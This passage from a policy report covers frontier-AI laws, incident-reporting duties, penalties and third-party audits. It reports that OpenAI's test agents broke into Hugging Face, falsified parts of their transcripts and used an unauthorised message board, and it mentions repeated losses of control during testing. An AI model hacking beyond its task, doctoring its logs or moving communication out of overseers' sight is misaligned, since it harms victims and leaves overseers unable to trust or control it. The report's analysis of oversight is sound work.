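It isn't obvious which companies the laws cover. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The real number above 10²⁶ is probably larger, because the state laws also count the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and outsiders can rarely measure either. New York and Illinois partly address this by requiring large developers to file a statement with the state and pay a share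 of the cost of supervision. California has no register, so it relies on companies to recognise that the law applies to them.

### Which of the 2026 incidents were reportable

A company in California has to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways such as helping to make a weapon
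- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so only the last item in the definition could apply. The agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and used a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and they were being tested on hacking rather than deception. A cautious lawyer might have told OpenAI to report the episode, but one could also argue that it did not show a greater risk of mass casualties. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal and the false tip to the Philadelphia police seem even less likely to meet the definition.

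The deadlines would have helped only a little if the Medicare breach had counted as a reportable incident. OpenAI found the breach after 54 days and told Australia after 83. California's deadline would have required a report by day 69, and New York's by about day 57. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so neither would have shortened the 54 days. The report would have gone to a state office in Sacramento or New York, with no requirement to tell the victim, and both states exempt these reports from public records requests.

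The EU's code has a wider list of reportable incidents. According to CSIS, the deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits that list much better. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte introduced in July, would also remove the condition about death or injury. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model.

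### Whether companies behaved differently

Counting safety frameworks before and after January 2026 would reveal little about the effect of California's law, because the companies it most clearly covers had already published theirs. The legislature acknowledged this in the bill, finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, though not all were reporting consistently. New York's law contains almost the same sentence.

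The resemblance has a political cause. According to Route Fifty, California's law passed only after significant changes that AI developers had sought. CSIS found that state bills mirroring what companies already did became law, while the toughest bills failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one of the toughest, California's SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The same few companies and academics advised on several of the American bills and on the EU's code. Oxford researchers cited by CSIS found that the code and the companies' own frameworks had much in common.

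If legislators copied existing company practices into law, compliance can't show that the laws changed anything. The voluntary frameworks were still useful as a first draft of legislation, because legislators might have struggled to write these duties in 2025 if companies had not been publishing frameworks since 2023.

The four developers in the AI Safety Index that still had no published framework in June 2026 are more informative. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so if one of its models passes 10²⁶ operations, its conduct would be a test of the California law. The other three, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, are much smaller and may fall outside the main duties.

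Release dates offer a cleaner test. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a safety report before or together with a new model. Publishing the report late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or releasing a model without one, as xAI did with Grok 4, now breaks that law. Anyone could count the days between release and report for every major model in the two years on either side of that date. The duty doesn't apply when a company shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company might again describe an early release as experimental, though that would be hard to defend if the general public were using the model.

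Incident reports can't yet show what difference a legal duty makes. California's emergency services office must publish its first summary of them in January 2027, combining the reports and removing the companies' names. New York's first summary is due in 2028, and Illinois's would be due in 2029 under its engrossed bill. Like the companies' own disclosures, the summaries will be hard to interpret, because a rise in reported incidents could mean more accidents or more honest reporting.

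California's law goes furthest beyond earlier promises by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This requirement is also the hardest for the public to observe, because the summaries are confidential. The public can't know whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned any of the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

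In Europe, companies that signed the code have slightly better transparency scores. Even if signing caused the difference, that difference would not measure the effect of a legal duty, because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The code is one way to show compliance.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

California's fines may be too small to deter a large developer. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, can release a model a week early by skipping its safety report, and the week is worth $20 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, about what OpenAI spends every two days on computing to search for old incidents. Larkfield would still profit even if the state were certain to catch it.

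The EU's maximum penalty is much higher, at 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. The FRONTIER Act would keep the $1 million figure but count each day as a separate violation, so defying it for a year could cost a company $365 million.

Small fines can still matter because being sued by a state is embarrassing, and a listed company has to explain the lawsuit to its investors. But the state laws depend heavily on that embarrassment, as the voluntary system does. California's penalty clause doesn't cover frontier developers with revenue under $500 million, although they too must report incidents and publish basic information about their models.

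### California against OpenAI

The biggest enforcement action so far, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relies on older law. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not the new AI act. The unfair competition law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

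Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

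No court has ruled on these claims, and the complaint is one side's account. It alleges, for example, that OpenAI itself said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. But according to OpenAI's published report, its own responders found the link on 20 July.

The investigation has already produced a higher count of incidents than OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while OpenAI's public list had 19 cases a month before the lawsuit. The two counts may define a case differently, but OpenAI gave the larger one to an official with subpoena power. Even that power had limits, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted letters.

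### Making a promise binding without a new law

The Federal Trade Commission could make an argument nationally that is similar to Bonta's about misleading assurances. It can act against a company whose public statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In the best-known example, the commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and settled the case with an order in 2012. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order.

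The seven-year gap illustrates the tool's weakness. A first broken promise usually leads to an order, and heavy fines follow only if the company breaks the order as well. The commission would also have to show that a promise about audits or testing mattered to customers, which is harder when the customer uses a chatbot to write emails than when the customer is a bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts. A company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it has probably deceived nobody. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead a task force that is meant to favor voluntary standards. California's AI act avoids some of these difficulties because it directly prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

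Customers can also write a promise into a contract. A government agency or a bank might refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts outside testing, and could then sue or cancel if the developer backed out. The managers of the Maven programme got better terms this way. But a contract protects only the buyer, and usually covers only the version the buyer uses. It can even weaken a public duty, as in California, where the state's act doesn't apply if it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

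The remaining route is a lawsuit by someone harmed. A negligence plaintiff must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, and a court can treat the company's published policy, or its rivals' usual practice, as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. That is why Ropes & Gray warned developers that the government's voluntary reviews could become the expected standard. None of the three state laws prevents such lawsuits, although New York's law and the engrossed Illinois bill specify that they create no private right to sue.

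A plaintiff can sue for negligence only after an injury, and must prove that the missing precaution caused it. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the developer can argue that this person is to blame, and New York's act expressly preserves that argument. A published policy can also hurt the developer, because skipping a promised test looks worse in court than never promising it.

Legislators have found more direct ways to tie promises to law. California's emergency services office can accept a federal rule, or even a federal guidance document, in place of the state's incident-reporting duty if the federal version is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then ignores the guidance breaks state law. The Accord couldn't be used this way because it has no reporting rules. An Illinois bill would have treated some developers as compliant if they agreed to be bound by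 the EU's code or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

### What the federal bills would add

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Obernolte's June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, sets out in detail how the government would license and oversee independent verification organisations. It would create two kinds of outside check. They differ from each other as much as they differ from the audits in the Accord and in Illinois.

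| | The Accord | Illinois (engrossed bill) | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner decides | Whether controls are "operating as intended" | Whether the developer complied with the act's rules | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| Who can do it | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The same as Illinois | An organisation with a federal licence |
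| Who gets the findings | A committee of the company's board | State officials and the public, with redactions | Federal and state officials and the public, with redactions | The Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously; the public, with redactions |
| When it starts | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | January 2028 | A year after the bill becomes law | A year after the first suitable licence |
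| Penalty for refusing | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |

The compliance audit would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Verification would apply only to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan naming the benchmarks and methods it would use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve the plan and could later revoke the licence, for example if the methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a model the organisation had verified proved unacceptably dangerous, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored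 its advice. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

The procedure after a bad report has deadlines, which the Accord lacks. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that is enough. The Commerce Department would receive the developer's response and the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop training, releasing or internally using the model. No outside examiner can currently trigger a process like this.

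Some of the old weaknesses would remain. Developers would still choose their verifiers, and lenient verifiers might attract more clients. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, like the surprise re-measurements in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't say how often. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had engaged in wilful misconduct. That might persuade small non-profits to take on the work, but it would also remove one reason for verifiers to be careful.

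Under this unusual standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh a model's help with medical research against a small chance that it contributes to a pandemic, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Whether audits can come before auditors

Legislators disagree about whether to require audits while qualified auditors are scarce and the standards are unfinished. California legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in the summer of 2025, then removed it before the final vote. The duty would not have started until 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to an analysis by a state Assembly committee. New York removed a similar duty from the RAISE Act after what CSIS described as fierce opposition. Illinois kept its audits and gave developers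 about 18 months to prepare.

The case for waiting is that a compulsory audit without a standard could be worse than none. The engrossed Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants' standards don't cover how to judge a test for biological weapons. Developers would all need auditors at once, and there are too few experienced evaluators to serve them all. Others might fill the gap with cheap reports, as some auditors did in Gujarat, and the public would trust audits that provided little assurance. The EU's code excuses a company from outside evaluation if it can't find qualified experts, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

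Supporters of starting now answer that auditors won't appear until companies have to hire them. The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois duty to the platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which went ahead despite Mozilla's warning about the shortage of auditors. An exception for when auditors are scarce also gives companies a reason not to look hard for one. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the EU's code, argues that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

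Much of this disagreement is about two different jobs. The first, checking whether a company kept the promises in its own framework, is fairly ordinary work. An auditor can check that Larkfield produced all six test reports it promised and compare their dates with the release date. That requires access and some technical knowledge but no settled science of AI safety, and Brundage and colleagues considered limited audits feasible at the start of 2026. The second job, judging whether those six tests are enough to prevent a disaster, needs standards that don't exist yet.

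Illinois mostly requires compliance audits, which are easier than verification, so its 2028 date looks achievable. However, an auditor there can report full compliance with a framework that commits the developer to almost nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, compliance audits would start a year after enactment whether or not the market was ready, while verification would wait until the government had licensed at least one organisation able to take on a client. The bill would also require the GAO to report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

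Under the waiting rule, an administration that disliked the law could delay licensing so that the duty to hire a verifier never began. But licensing a single verifier would start the countdown to that duty for every very large developer, even if that verifier could take only one of them as a client.
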